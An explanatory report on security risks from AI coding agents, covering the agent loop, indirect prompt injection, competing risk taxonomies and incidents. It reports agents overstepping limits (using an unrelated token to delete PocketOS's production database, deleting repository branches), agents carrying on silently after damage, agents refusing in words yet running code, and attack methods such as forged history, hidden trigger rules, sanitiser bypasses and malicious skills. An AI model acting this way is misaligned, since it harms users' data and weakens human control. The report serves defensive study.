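# Execution risks and data-borne risks from AI agents that act on computer systems

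## How an AI agent acts on a computer

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, software carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses the next action. Programmers use agents such as Claude Code (from Anthropic), Codex CLI (OpenAI) and Gemini CLI (Google) to read and change the files of a software project, run commands and fetch material from the network. This loop can cause harm through what the agent runs, such as a command that deletes the wrong directory. It can also cause harm through the data the agent reads, sends or rewrites. For example, the agent may follow an instruction that a stranger planted in a web page, or copy a password into a public message.

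A language model cannot act on a computer directly. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model in isolation as a function from a sequence of tokens, the small integer-coded units in which models process text, to a probability distribution over the next token. This function has no side effects. When an agent deletes a file, the model produces text requesting the deletion, and an ordinary program carries it out.

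### One pass through the loop

The harness is an ordinary program that builds the model's input, carries out the model's requests and applies whatever permission rules the user has set. The context is all the text available to the model when it chooses the next action. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) gives an unusually complete account of how the harness and the context fit together in OpenAI's Codex.

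The harness first assembles the context. In Codex, this starts with a system message, the definitions of the available tools and general instructions for the model. The harness then adds a description of the limits on file and network access, any standing instructions the user has configured, and a note of the current directory. The user's request comes last. Most of these items have a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in decreasing order of priority) that indicates how much weight the model should give them.

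The model then outputs either a final message to the user or a tool call. A tool call is a structured request for the harness to do something, and nothing happens on the machine until the harness acts on it. For the shell tool, which runs typed commands, the call contains the command, the directory to run it in and a time limit.

The harness then checks the request against its rules. It may run the command immediately, ask the user first, or refuse. After a refusal, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result, and according to Anthropic it typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. If the harness runs the command, it appends the output to the context and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model answers without a tool call.

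Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, put the cycle into a compact notation. Write *ctx* for the context, *t* for a tool, **a** for its arguments and *o* for the observation that comes back:

- the model reads *ctx* and proposes (*t*, **a**);
- the harness executes (*t*, **a**) and obtains *o*;
- the next pass starts from *ctx* · *o*, the old context with the observation added at the end.

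Bouras and colleagues sort tools by effect into read, write and exec. Exec, which means running a shell command, is by far the broadest, since an unrestricted command can itself read secrets, rewrite files, install software or open a network connection. Because the harness performs all these effects and the model only proposes them, they regard the harness as the natural place to control them. However, the harness can inspect a command only before it starts and cannot monitor what the resulting program does. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* (2026) cites this limit to argue for controls in the operating system as well.

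A short session from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code shows the loop at its normal scale. A user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in one file. On the first pass the model asks for the test suite to run, and three failures come back. On the second it reads the source file and the test file. On the third it edits the source and runs the tests again, which now pass, and on the fourth it writes a sentence to the user and stops. (Anthropic calls each of these passes a turn. Bolin uses the same word for the whole exchange, from request to final message, and notes that it could contain hundreds of tool calls.)

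The context grows as the agent works. In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so a web page that the agent fetched early on is still in the prompt many steps later, when the model is choosing what to run. Every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens it can process at once. Near that limit, the harness compacts the conversation by replacing the older part with something shorter. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in a session may be lost when this happens, and advises users to keep lasting rules in a project file that the harness inserts afresh with every request. An instruction such as "do not touch the production database" is therefore safer in that file than in the opening message, but in both places it is only text for the model to follow, and nothing enforces it.

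### Whose permissions the agent has

When a developer starts an agent on a laptop, the operating system treats it like any other program the developer has started and lets it do whatever the developer's user account may do. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), an audit of agents' source code, describes how every stage of the agent, from the part that takes in untrusted text to the part that issues commands, therefore runs with the full privileges of the person who launched it. No internal boundary would contain a fault in one stage.

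Li and colleagues reach the same conclusion by comparing agents with operating systems. They took 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and looked for a counterpart to each in deployed agents. Only 11 had a full equivalent and 65 had none. Most of the missing mechanisms were protections, such as the separation of privileged from unprivileged code. How much weight this count deserves depends on whether an agent should be judged as an operating system. Whether or not it should, whatever the model outputs runs with the user's authority by default, even if the idea came from a downloaded file rather than the user.

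That authority includes credentials. A credential is a secret, such as a password, an API key or a login token, that proves to a service that a request comes from someone entitled to make it. A program sends an API key with its request, and the service usually cannot tell who is holding the key. Developers' machines hold many credentials. NVIDIA's security testers list keys in environment variables (settings that a program inherits from whatever started it), cloud credentials in the home directory, SSH keys for logging in to other machines, and tokens in .env files inside the project.

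*Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026) contrasts coding agents with general-purpose assistants. Users deliberately give a general-purpose assistant an email password or a card number so that it can act with it, whereas a coding agent gets comparable access because of where it runs. Credentials also extend the coding agent's reach beyond the laptop to cloud accounts, databases and other people's repositories. Protecting the host machine may therefore do nothing to stop an agent from misusing a remote service through a legitimate login, as *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) points out.

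Users can limit what an agent can reach. The workspace is the directory of files that the user gives the agent to work on, normally the project folder. It does not confine the agent by itself, because a shell command can name any other path that the account can open. A sandbox is an enforced boundary on the files, processes and network that a program can reach. The operating system, a container or a virtual machine can provide one. As Anthropic explains, a permission prompt determines whether a command runs, while a sandbox restricts what the command can access once it is running.

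A sandbox can restrict reading and writing differently. According to Anthropic's description in May 2026, Claude Code's sandboxed shell commands could by default write only in the working directory and its subdirectories, but could read the entire computer except for certain denied directories. A user who takes "sandboxed" to mean that the agent is confined to the project folder would not expect it to be able to read files elsewhere.

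Security engineers use the term blast radius for the most damage that a failure could do, given what the agent can reach. If an agent mistakenly runs a delete command inside a disposable container, rebuilding the container takes a few minutes. The same command on a laptop with a live connection to a customer database could destroy the database. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) states as a general rule that the potential impact of a harmful action scales with the agent's authorised capabilities and its access to tools. The rule holds whether an attacker, a vague request or a model error caused the action.

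### Instructions and data in one stream

The model receives role markers as tokens in the same sequence as the text they mark. The roles are therefore not access rights, although they are ranked like them, with the system message at the top and tool output at the bottom. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) identifies the lack of separation between trusted and untrusted text at the source as a basic weakness of agents, because the model processes both together in a single stream.

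Training substitutes for a separation between instructions and data. OpenAI trains its models to give system instructions the highest priority, followed by the developer's instructions, the user's, and finally anything in tool outputs. It has found that this training makes the models more robust against hostile text in tool outputs. A model can still misapply the ranking, because applying it is a learned behavior.

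Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined models' internal activity to find out why. They wrapped identical passages in different role markers and trained a simple classifier to recognise from that activity which marker a passage had. Since the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the marker. They then applied it to a conversation about gardening. For text in the style of a model's private reasoning, the classifier's average probability that the text was reasoning was 85% with the correct marker, 83% with all markers removed, and 85% with the user marker. The result therefore depended on the text's style and hardly at all on its marker. This case study used one small model, but Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in others.

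This makes prompt injection possible, in which the model, against the user's wishes, treats text in the material the agent is processing as an instruction. The term dates from 2022. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications, one of which contains a hidden line telling the model to approve it. The applicant has no access to the recruiter's system and only has to write something that the system will later read. Security specialists call this indirect prompt injection.

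David C's title refers to an older attack on databases, in which someone types database code into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token from the tokens so far. David C therefore doubts that anyone will ever eliminate prompt injection the way programmers can eliminate the database attack, and recommends limiting what the surrounding system can do.

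Training a model to ignore every instruction outside the user's own message would make a coding agent much less useful, because its work includes following instructions it finds. For example, a project's README file explains how to build the software, and many projects also contain a file named AGENTS.md, written for agents, which the harness loads automatically. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that agents often should follow new instructions of this sort, but notes that there is no deterministic mechanism for deciding when this is safe. The agent's loop increases the risk because, as Díaz and colleagues point out, every cycle is another opportunity for malicious data to redirect the plan.

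Mistaking data for instructions is dangerous because an agent inherits its user's permissions. Computer scientists call a program a confused deputy when it uses its high privileges on behalf of someone who has few. For example, a stranger who can only post text on a website cannot run commands on a developer's laptop, but the developer's agent can, and it may be reading the stranger's text.

### A bug to fix

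Suppose a developer maintains a web application whose code is public. A user reports a bug by opening an issue, a post on the project's page that anyone with an account can write. The developer starts an agent in the project's directory on a laptop and asks it to fix the bug. That directory also holds a .env file, a plain text file containing the API keys that the application loads when it starts.

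This is routine work for an agent. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* (2026) opens with almost the same job: review a bug report, write and test a fix, push it and ask a human for review. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) bases its security model on a similar scenario, in which an agent with broad privileges has an issue to resolve, a repository and a shell. The environment contains keys that the agent can read but that must never reach an untrusted recipient. During the job, the agent will do roughly the following.

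- It reads the issue and the comments below it, the README and AGENTS.md files, source code, test results and perhaps the web page of some library. Bouras and colleagues would trust only the developer's request, the system prompt the developer configured and the developer's private settings. Everything from the repository or from command output counts as untrusted. The issue itself is awkward, because a harness may paste a stranger's post straight into the task description. It may also contain text that a human reader does not see: GitHub warns that people can hide messages in issues and comments, and filters hidden characters out before its own cloud agent receives them.
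- It runs searches, the test suite, probably a small script to reproduce the bug, and possibly an installer for a missing package. Running the tests also runs the project's own code, including parts that outside contributors wrote, with the developer's permissions.
- It writes changes to the source files, a new test, some temporary files, and a commit that records the change in the project's history.
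- It sends the context to the company that hosts the model, on every pass through the loop and whether or not there is a sandbox. If a failing test happens to print the application's settings, the API keys go along. An installer contacts a package registry. At the end the agent pushes its commit to the public repository and opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the change, with a description that anyone can read.

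The agent does not need to see the keys to make the repair, but it can still open the .env file because the file is in the workspace and belongs to the developer's account.

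## What counts as an execution risk and what counts as a data-borne risk

Execution risk is the risk of harm from the operations an agent causes a machine or service to carry out. In the bug-fixing job, the agent might run a clean-up command in the wrong directory, or an installer might bring in a package that contains malware. The agent might also cause an operation beyond the developer's laptop, for example by sending a request that leads a cloud provider to delete a server.

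Data-borne risk is the risk of harm from the content an agent takes in, passes on or rewrites. It covers three things that can go wrong in the same job:

- Data the agent reads can mislead it. A comment under the bug report may contain an instruction from a stranger, or a library's web page may describe an old version.
- Data the agent sends can reach someone who is not entitled to it. The API keys from the .env file might end up in the public description of the pull request.
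- Data the agent transforms can come out wrong. While reformatting a settings file, the agent might drop a line or change a number without causing any error message.

Execution risks and data-borne risks need different checks. Catching a harmful operation requires examining the command, the files it touches and the account it uses, while catching harmful content requires knowing where the text came from, who may see it, or what it contained before the agent rewrote it. Many tool calls need both. An upload, for example, is a network operation that also transfers whatever the file contains.

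### How others divide the risks

Several companies and researchers have drawn lines similar to the one between execution risks and data-borne risks, but in different places. The distinction is not a standard, and no organisation is responsible for defining it. CoSAI, the Coalition for Secure AI, describes agreement between vendors on AI security as rare. OWASP (2025), which publishes widely used lists of software security risks, has ten categories for agents, including unexpected code execution, the poisoning of an agent's memory and context, tool misuse and the abuse of privileges.

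Google's version is the closest in wording. Díaz and colleagues name two main risks: rogue actions, which are unintended, harmful or against policy, and sensitive data disclosure, in which an agent improperly reveals private information. Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment*, a questionnaire for security staff, narrows a rogue action to an operation that does not match the user's intent. The categories overlap because a rogue action depends on intent and a disclosure depends on the outcome. Díaz and colleagues' example of a rogue action, an agent that processes a malicious email and leaks the user's data, is also a disclosure. Errors in rewritten data have no category of their own and would presumably count as rogue actions.

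A definition based on intent must also specify whose intent counts. Adam Shostack, a specialist in threat modelling, raises this problem in *Google's approach to AI Agents* on the Shostack + Friends Blog. If a travel company uses a Google model to buy a customer a ticket, the customer, the travel company and Google may all want different things from the model.

In its guidance on OpenClaw, Microsoft separates where code executes from where instructions propagate. OpenClaw is an agent that people run on their own machines and extend with skills, which are add-ons containing code. Code executes on the machine that runs OpenClaw, while instructions propagate through the text that agents read. Microsoft's example of the latter is Moltbook, a platform where agents read each other's posts, so one malicious post can reach many of them. Microsoft distinguishes the two because they behave differently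 under attack and different teams usually manage them. Both are routes of attack. The possible consequences, such as leaked credentials or a compromised machine, are listed separately, and a malicious skill or post could lead to any of them.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes nearly the same two risks but applies both to every external resource that a user gives an agent. Each resource is a code execution risk and a possible source of prompt injection. For example, a connector that links an agent to GitHub may pass every malware check and still load a README with hidden instructions into the agent's context. Engineers can reduce the code risk by reviewing the connector's source, verifying its signature and pinning its version, but these measures don't address the text that the connector fetches. If Anthropic is right, it would be a mistake to sort resources into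 dangerous code and dangerous data, because each resource needs both kinds of check.

NVIDIA's guidance on sandboxing has "execution risk" in its title, but the main threat it covers is indirect prompt injection, where the cause is hostile data. The harms it covers include malware on the machine and the theft of secrets, such as API keys. NVIDIA explicitly excludes inaccurate or manipulated output from AI tools, such as a wrong figure in a file, and treats it as the user's responsibility.

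*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveys 39 papers and divides the problem by stage. Prompt injection research studies how attackers can influence a model's choices, while execution security research studies what those choices can then do to the machine. Rashidi argues that the stages deserve separate study because a well-behaved model can still do damage if the surrounding system allows it, and a hijacked model can't if the system refuses its requests. The hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 made a similar distinction in its rules for attacks on coding agents, which required entries to cross a security boundary and excluded those that merely manipulated the model's output.

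Rashidi's argument about the hijacked model holds only where the system's rules forbid the action. Anthropic describes how a malicious file led its Cowork product to upload a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account, even though the sandbox "worked perfectly." The egress control, a rule enforced outside the agent that limits where data can go, allowed traffic to Anthropic's own address because the product could not work without it, but did not check whose account would receive the files.

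In *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction based on how agents are designed. How an agent observes software determines what it can know, and how it executes actions determines what it can cause. They also distinguish where a failure becomes visible from where someone introduced the condition that allowed it. For instance, an agent may delete the wrong thing while running because whoever deployed it gave it too broad a permission months earlier.

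### Causes and effects

Much of the disagreement arises because some of these schemes classify risks by cause and others by effect. Microsoft and Anthropic classify them by point of entry, while Google's "data disclosure" category describes an effect, whatever caused it.

Some lists use both principles at once. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing agents, sorts risks by what an agent can do, with code execution in one group and access to files and data in another. The file and data group contains file deletion, database overload, exposure of sensitive records and prompt injection through malicious files. Prompt injection is a cause, and the other three are effects. The framework also treats file deletion as a data risk because the user loses data, though it would be an execution risk if classified by the operation the agent ran.

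Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCanary*, object to lists that mix the two principles. Their test suite for agents describes each risk by an entry (how the unsafe influence arrives or arises) and an impact (the resulting harm). Five entries and seven impacts give 35 combinations. Separating them is useful because neither determines the other. Indirect prompt injection can lead to a leak, a contaminated memory or an unauthorised payment, and damage to local files can start with an injection, a malicious skill or a malicious user. Contaminated memory is an impact when an attacker plants something in the agent's memory, and an entry when the agent later acts on it.

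*AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, classifies risks along three dimensions, which are the source of the risk, the way the agent fails, and the real-world harm. It particularly criticises lists that put prompt injection next to unauthorised access as if they were the same sort of thing. However, one passage treats unauthorised access as a harm and another treats it as agent behaviour, so even with three dimensions, it is not obvious where a given item belongs.

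The division between execution and data-borne risks also mixes causes, such as misleading data, with effects, such as leaks and corrupted files. Data-borne risks are grouped together because someone has to examine content to find the problem, which makes the division more useful for choosing controls than for counting incidents. The matrix in *AgentCanary* is better for comparing how often different attacks succeed.

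### Two tests and four hard cases

Two questions can help to sort a particular incident. They are a working device and come from none of the schemes above.

- The honest-data test: if all the data the agent received were honest, and every recipient were entitled to what they got, would the harm remain? If it would, the operations themselves are the likely problem.
- The authorised-operations test: if every operation stayed within the resources that the agent had authority to use, would the harm remain? If it would, tighter limits on the agent's reach would not have prevented it, and the content is the likely problem.

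"Authority" here means what the person responsible assigned to the agent for the task, such as one project folder and a test database. It is often much narrower than what the agent's credentials allow. If an incident involves several harms, the tests apply to each one separately.

| Case | Harm remains with honest data and entitled recipients? | Harm remains if operations stay within authorised resources? | Kind of risk |
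|---|---|---|---|
| A production database deleted through a remote API | Yes | No | Execution |
| An email sent to the wrong Mike | No | Yes | Data-borne (data sent) |
| A spreadsheet with altered figures | Yes | Yes | Data-borne (data transformed), by definition only |
| A poisoned README that leads to a malicious install | No | No, if the limits are tight | Both |

The database belonged to PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. In April 2026 an agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes. According to the founder, Jer Crane, in PC Gamer, the agent hit a credential mismatch and chose to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It used an API token it had found that was unrelated to the task. The volume held the production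 database, which customers were using, and the deletion took nine seconds. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage and significant data loss, although Railway later recovered all the data.

No one had lied to the agent and no data had gone to the wrong person, so the harm passes the honest-data test. The authorised-operations test is harder to apply. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that the request carried a valid token and that Railway's API treated it just as it would a request from an ordinary deployment script. The token covered everything in the customer's account, although Railway also offered tokens for a single project. Whether the deletion was authorised therefore depends on whether the agent's authority extended to everything the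 token allowed or only to the staging environment it had been working in.

The narrower meaning of "authorised" is more useful. Under the wider one, almost anything an agent does with a working credential would count as authorised, so the test would hardly ever identify an execution risk. Rashidi identifies the same gap in access controls generally. They specify whether a type of action is permitted, but not whether anyone wanted a particular action. Railway (2026) responded by making volume deletions through the API reversible for 48 hours, as deletions through the dashboard already were. This remedy works under either meaning.

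Díaz and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to "email Mike about the project update", and the agent sends sensitive information to the wrong Mike. If he had been entitled to it, there would have been no leak. Under the authorised-operations test, the harm remains because the agent was supposed to read the address book and send an email, so the case is data-borne. Díaz and colleagues classify it as a rogue action because the agent departed from what the user meant. Both classifications are reasonable. Treating the case as a rogue action suggests asking the user which Mike they meant, while treating it as a leak suggests checking the recipient against the list of people who may see the project, which would also catch cases where the user picked the wrong Mike.

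The spreadsheet case fits the tests least well. Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a sheet of expenses, and the agent changes two of the figures in the process. The original figures were correct, the reader is entitled to see them, and the agent wrote only to the file it was supposed to edit, so the harm remains under both tests. Screening the agent's inputs, checking its recipients and confining its operations would all miss the error, so somebody has to compare the result with the original.

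An unrequested deletion inside the agent's own workspace gives the same two answers but is an execution risk, so only the definitions separate it from the spreadsheet case. The deletion was itself an unwanted operation, whereas the user wanted the agent to write to the spreadsheet and the content came out wrong. Harms from unrequested actions may be fairly common. Rashidi reports on a benchmark of 500 scenarios that measured how often coding agents take actions nobody requested. When the researchers removed an explicit statement of the authorised scope from the prompt, the rate for Claude Code rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. The agent had permission to take these actions, and none of the access-control papers in the survey deals with the problem.

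In the poisoned README example, a project's README contains an instruction to install a package with malware in it, and the agent complies. If the README had not been poisoned, the agent would not have installed the package. Tight limits on operations could also have prevented the harm, for instance by blocking the malware from reading keys outside the project or contacting an attacker's server. Whether such limits help depends on what the agent was authorised to do. If the developer allowed it to install any package, and the malware only alters source code in the workspace, the harm would still occur under the authorised-operations test, and limits on the agent's reach would not prevent it. Microsoft describes the core risk of agents like OpenClaw as the combination of untrusted code and untrusted instructions in one loop that runs with valid credentials.

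### Attack, secrecy and location

Both kinds of risk include attacks and accidents. The PocketOS deletion and the email to the wrong Mike were accidents, whereas the README was an attack. Google's questionnaire states that a rogue action may result from a model's mistake or from prompt injection. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) likewise includes accidental leaks, which it calls unintended data exposure, where an agent puts sensitive information into an output, a log or a tool call without recognising that it is private. Anthropic sorts security risks to agents by whether a careless or malicious user, a misbehaving model or an outside attacker is at fault. It limits what an agent can reach because such a limit works in all three cases, since credentials that never enter the sandbox, for example, cannot leak from it.

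Security engineers also divide harms into losses of confidentiality, in which someone sees data they should not, and losses of integrity, in which data or systems change without authorisation. This division only partly matches the one between data-borne and execution risks. A loss of confidentiality is always at least partly data-borne, even when malware did the copying, because it involves a recipient who is not entitled to the data. A loss of integrity can come from an execution risk or from a data-borne one, as with the altered spreadsheet. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) lists leaks of private data separately and groups unauthorised actions with data corruption, since both violate integrity. That grouping would put the PocketOS database in the same category as the spreadsheet, although a narrower token could have protected the database but not the spreadsheet.

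Location also does not distinguish execution risks from data-borne risks. The PocketOS deletion happened on a provider's servers, but an agent whose tools have no network access can still corrupt a spreadsheet on a laptop. Location matters more for how long a safety check remains valid. Anthropic points out that a user can read the code of a locally installed tool and keep it at a chosen version, whereas a remote tool can change at any time after the user approves it. The change might affect what the tool does or what text it returns to the agent, so it could introduce either kind of risk.

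## How the commands and code an agent runs cause harm

An agent may run a destructive command by mistake, or an application may run model-written code without isolating it. A package may bring code written by a stranger onto the machine, or the agent may go beyond its task to reach a goal. How much harm results depends largely on whose permissions the operation used and whether anyone can undo it.

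### A destructive command issued in error

In February 2026, Claude Code deleted the database, network and servers behind the course platform of DataTalks.Club. Alexey Grigorev, the engineer who was using the agent, published a first-hand account under the name alexeyondata, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. He managed his infrastructure on Amazon Web Services (AWS) with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources to match a written description. Terraform keeps a state file listing everything it manages, and its "destroy" command deletes whatever is on that list. The deletion happened as follows:

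1. Grigorev added a new website to the Terraform setup that already ran the course platform, which saved perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The agent advised him to keep the two separate.
2. He had recently changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and began to create everything again. He noticed and stopped it, but by then there were some duplicates.
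3. He asked the agent to find and delete the duplicates. Meanwhile he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer so that the agent could compare the two.
4. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the real course platform. Grigorev didn't notice.
5. The agent announced that it would use "destroy" because this would be cleaner than deleting the duplicates one by one. Grigorev found this logical and let it run.

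Fortune (2026) attributes the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but the deletion also required the old state file to replace the current one. The command would have been correct with the replaced file, so reading the command alone would not have revealed the problem.

The agent was doing a task Grigorev had given it, using his access to AWS, while he watched. He could not undo the deletion himself because the database's automated snapshots had disappeared with it. AWS support found a snapshot that he couldn't see in his console and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. Without that snapshot, he would have lost two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. Grigorev now keeps backups that Terraform does not manage, and a scheduled job restores one every night to check that it works.

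Much smaller slips can be just as destructive. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tried to delete a file named "~". In a shell, an unquoted tilde stands for the user's home directory, so the agent deleted that directory instead.

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, mostly GitHub issues, of agents misusing files. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 harnesses. They classified 158 as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks and 83 as weaknesses that had not yet caused harm. Among the 207 incidents and attacks, 44% involved unwanted writes (such as replacing source code with placeholders), 39% deletion and 17% leaked secrets. The harm reached beyond the project folder in 42%.

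Where the reports showed whether the user could recover, 40% of cases involved at least some permanent loss, including the 23% that were total losses. Another 31% were easy to reverse, often with the version control system git, and the remaining 29% took substantial effort to reverse. Git can only restore files that it tracks. In the bug-fixing job, it could bring back a deleted source file but probably not the .env file, since developers normally exclude files containing keys from the repository. Users also can't rely on the agent to warn them, since it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of the reports that described its reaction.

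Zhong and colleagues often found several causes in one report. Harness failures contributed to the incidents in 218 reports, model errors in 168, and users' approval habits in 105. Only 21 involved prompt injection, so most of these cases did not depend on a stranger's instructions. The figures help show how agents fail, but they cannot show how often agents cause damage, because nobody knows how many sessions went well, and people are more likely to post about a wiped drive than about a file they restored in a minute.

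### Model-written code run without isolation

Some applications have a model write a program, which they then run immediately. *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems*, from NVIDIA's security testers, describes an internal analytics tool of this type. The tool used PandasAI, a library that lets people ask questions about a table of data in ordinary language. The library sent the question to a model, which wrote Python code to answer it, and the application ran the code in its own environment.

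Before running the code, PandasAI passed it through a sanitiser, a filter that looks for dangerous operations and restricts what the code can do directly. However, the trusted libraries had imported other libraries, and the testers found that code could reach dangerous functions through those. With a carefully worded question, they could get the model to write code that passed the filter and ran commands of their choice on the machine, which is known as remote code execution.

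The permissions here belonged to the application, not the person asking the question, so someone allowed only to ask about sales figures could use whatever access the application had on its server. With a coding agent on a developer's laptop, by contrast, the person giving the instructions usually owns the files at risk.

An outside researcher publicly reported a problem with the filter in April 2023, and NVIDIA reported more in June 2024. The maintainers released a first set of fixes that July. In November they confirmed that the fixes stopped the original demonstration, but five days later NVIDIA showed them ways around the fixes. The vulnerability received the public identifier CVE-2024-12366 in February 2025. The maintainers have since added an extension that runs the code in a container and a second model that checks whether code is safe. NVIDIA expects attackers to get around the second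 model too.

NVIDIA found the flaw in a security evaluation and describes no actual damage from it. Whether the harm from a real attack could be undone would depend on what the code did. An operator can rebuild a server but cannot take back customer records that the code has already sent elsewhere. Running each user's code in its own sandbox reduces both the damage an operator would have to repair and the data an attacker could steal.

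Researchers have also measured how readily agents run harmful code. Guo and colleagues published an early benchmark, RedCode, in 2024. According to Rashidi, they tested 19 models on the benchmark, which has more than 4,000 test cases in Python and Bash, a shell language. Agents were more likely to refuse risky operations on the operating system than code with subtle flaws.

In *CIBER*, Ba, Li and Li (2026) turned 25 of RedCode's scenarios into attacks on two code interpreters, agents that write and run code on request. OpenInterpreter gives the model direct access to the terminal, while OpenCodeInterpreter scans the code for forbidden syntax and runs it in a sandbox. They ran 57,000 tests with six models, attacking through the user's request, tampered tool output, a forged conversation history, or a rule hidden in the system prompt that a trigger phrase activates. An agent may refuse in words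 and run the code anyway, so Ba and colleagues inspected the container afterwards to see what had changed.

Attacks that expressed the harmful task in ordinary language succeeded 56.3% of the time on average. Forged history worked best, at 73.3%, and the hidden rule worst, at 20.3%. Across all six models, step-by-step descriptions of the harmful code succeeded more often (62.5%) than the code itself (48.4%). Ba and colleagues suggest that a description lets the model write its own version, which a filter for known patterns may not recognise. The PandasAI filter had a similar weakness, since it could not cover every way to write the same operation.

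A controlled comparison by Ba and colleagues gives only weak support for their conclusion that OpenCodeInterpreter's design provides a "safety floor". They ran the same model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, in both interpreters. With OpenCodeInterpreter, attack success fell from 87.1% to 66.9% for forged history and from 67.5% to 62.0% for direct requests, but rose from 69.6% to 72.4% for tampered tool output and from 28.5% to 38.0% for the hidden rule. The overall average fell only slightly, from 63.2% to 60.0%.

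These rates do not predict what happens in ordinary use, because every test was an attack and some gave the attacker extensive access. For example, the tampering test on OpenCodeInterpreter replaced the model's code with the attacker's, so the model could not refuse. An attack counted as a success if the action took effect inside the test container, and one scenario only involved listing the files in a directory. The models are also old, and the newest, GPT-5-mini, had the lowest average rate at 48.0%.

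### Packages and skills from strangers

Most software uses packages that other people wrote. In the bug-fixing job, a test might fail because a package is missing. The model outputs an install command, and the harness runs it. The package manager downloads the package and any others it depends on, and may run scripts that they contain. These scripts run with the agent's permissions, which by default are the developer's.

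According to *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026), coding agents run Python's install command without inspecting the package. Many human developers don't inspect it either, but an agent can install several packages in one session while nobody is watching. Scanning for malicious code does not always help, because an attacker who can edit a project's setup instructions may only need to change where a package comes from or name a version with a known vulnerability.

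A developer asked to approve a command may not be able to tell that it is harmful. Zhong and colleagues give the example of an agent that builds a project with a malicious dependency. The approval prompt shows an ordinary build command, so the developer approves it without being able to see that the dependency's build script will read their SSH key and change their shell settings.

Agents also choose poor packages without an attacker's help. In tests reported in *YUL* (2026), agents declared an outdated dependency in 29% of runs with Anthropic's Opus and 39% of runs with a DeepSeek model. An outdated package often works well, but it may contain flaws that its maintainers have since fixed and that attackers can look up.

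Skills carry a similar risk because they can include scripts for the agent to run as well as written instructions. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a June 2026 case in which a deceptive skill called "DeepSeek-Claw" got both developers and agents to run malicious installation steps.

Estimates of how common malicious skills are vary widely:

- *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirms 157 in a snapshot of 98,380 skills, or about 0.16%. A single actor was behind 54.1% of the activity.
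- In *MalSkills* (2026), an automated detector flagged 620 skills from a collection of about 150,000, and two researchers confirmed by hand that 400 were malicious. They came from seven registries, the sites where people share skills. Three of these already claimed to have security measures, and together they held 262 malicious skills that nobody had previously disclosed.
- *SKILLLITE* cites a report by Cisco that attackers had planted more than 800 in ClawHub, a registry for OpenClaw skills. That was roughly 20% of the registry.

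The two low figures include only skills that researchers detected and confirmed, so the true numbers are probably higher. The ClawHub figure describes one registry after a large campaign and is weak evidence about other registries. A user's risk therefore depends heavily on where and when they install a skill. The malware is mostly familiar. Among 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, *MalSkillBench* (2026) finds credential theft, data exfiltration and other outcomes standard for malicious packages.

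Removing the package or skill does not necessarily undo the damage. Registries removed all 157 skills in *Do Not Mention This to the User* after the researchers reported them. This prevents new installations but doesn't clean machines that have already run the code. If the code copied an API key, the developer has to cancel the key and check what the thief did with it. The code may also have left files that run later.

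### Going beyond the task

An agent can also cause harm by running a command that works correctly but that nobody wanted it to run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* distinguishes this "overeager" behaviour from honest mistakes. An overeager agent works towards the user's goal but takes a step the user would not have approved, such as using a credential it happened to find. In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges what an action will affect, for example by treating a shared resource as one set up for testing. Anthropic's internal log of overeager actions includes deleting remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, and attempting to change the structure of a production database.

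The deletion of the PocketOS production database involved both problems. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane explains that the agent found a token he had created to add and remove web domains, and that he did not know the token could also delete a storage volume. When asked afterwards, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. It also listed the safety rules it had broken, including one against destructive git commands that the user hadn't requested. A model's explanation of its actions is generated text, so it is weak evidence of why the agent acted. This one fits the sequence of events, however, and the rules failed to stop the deletion.

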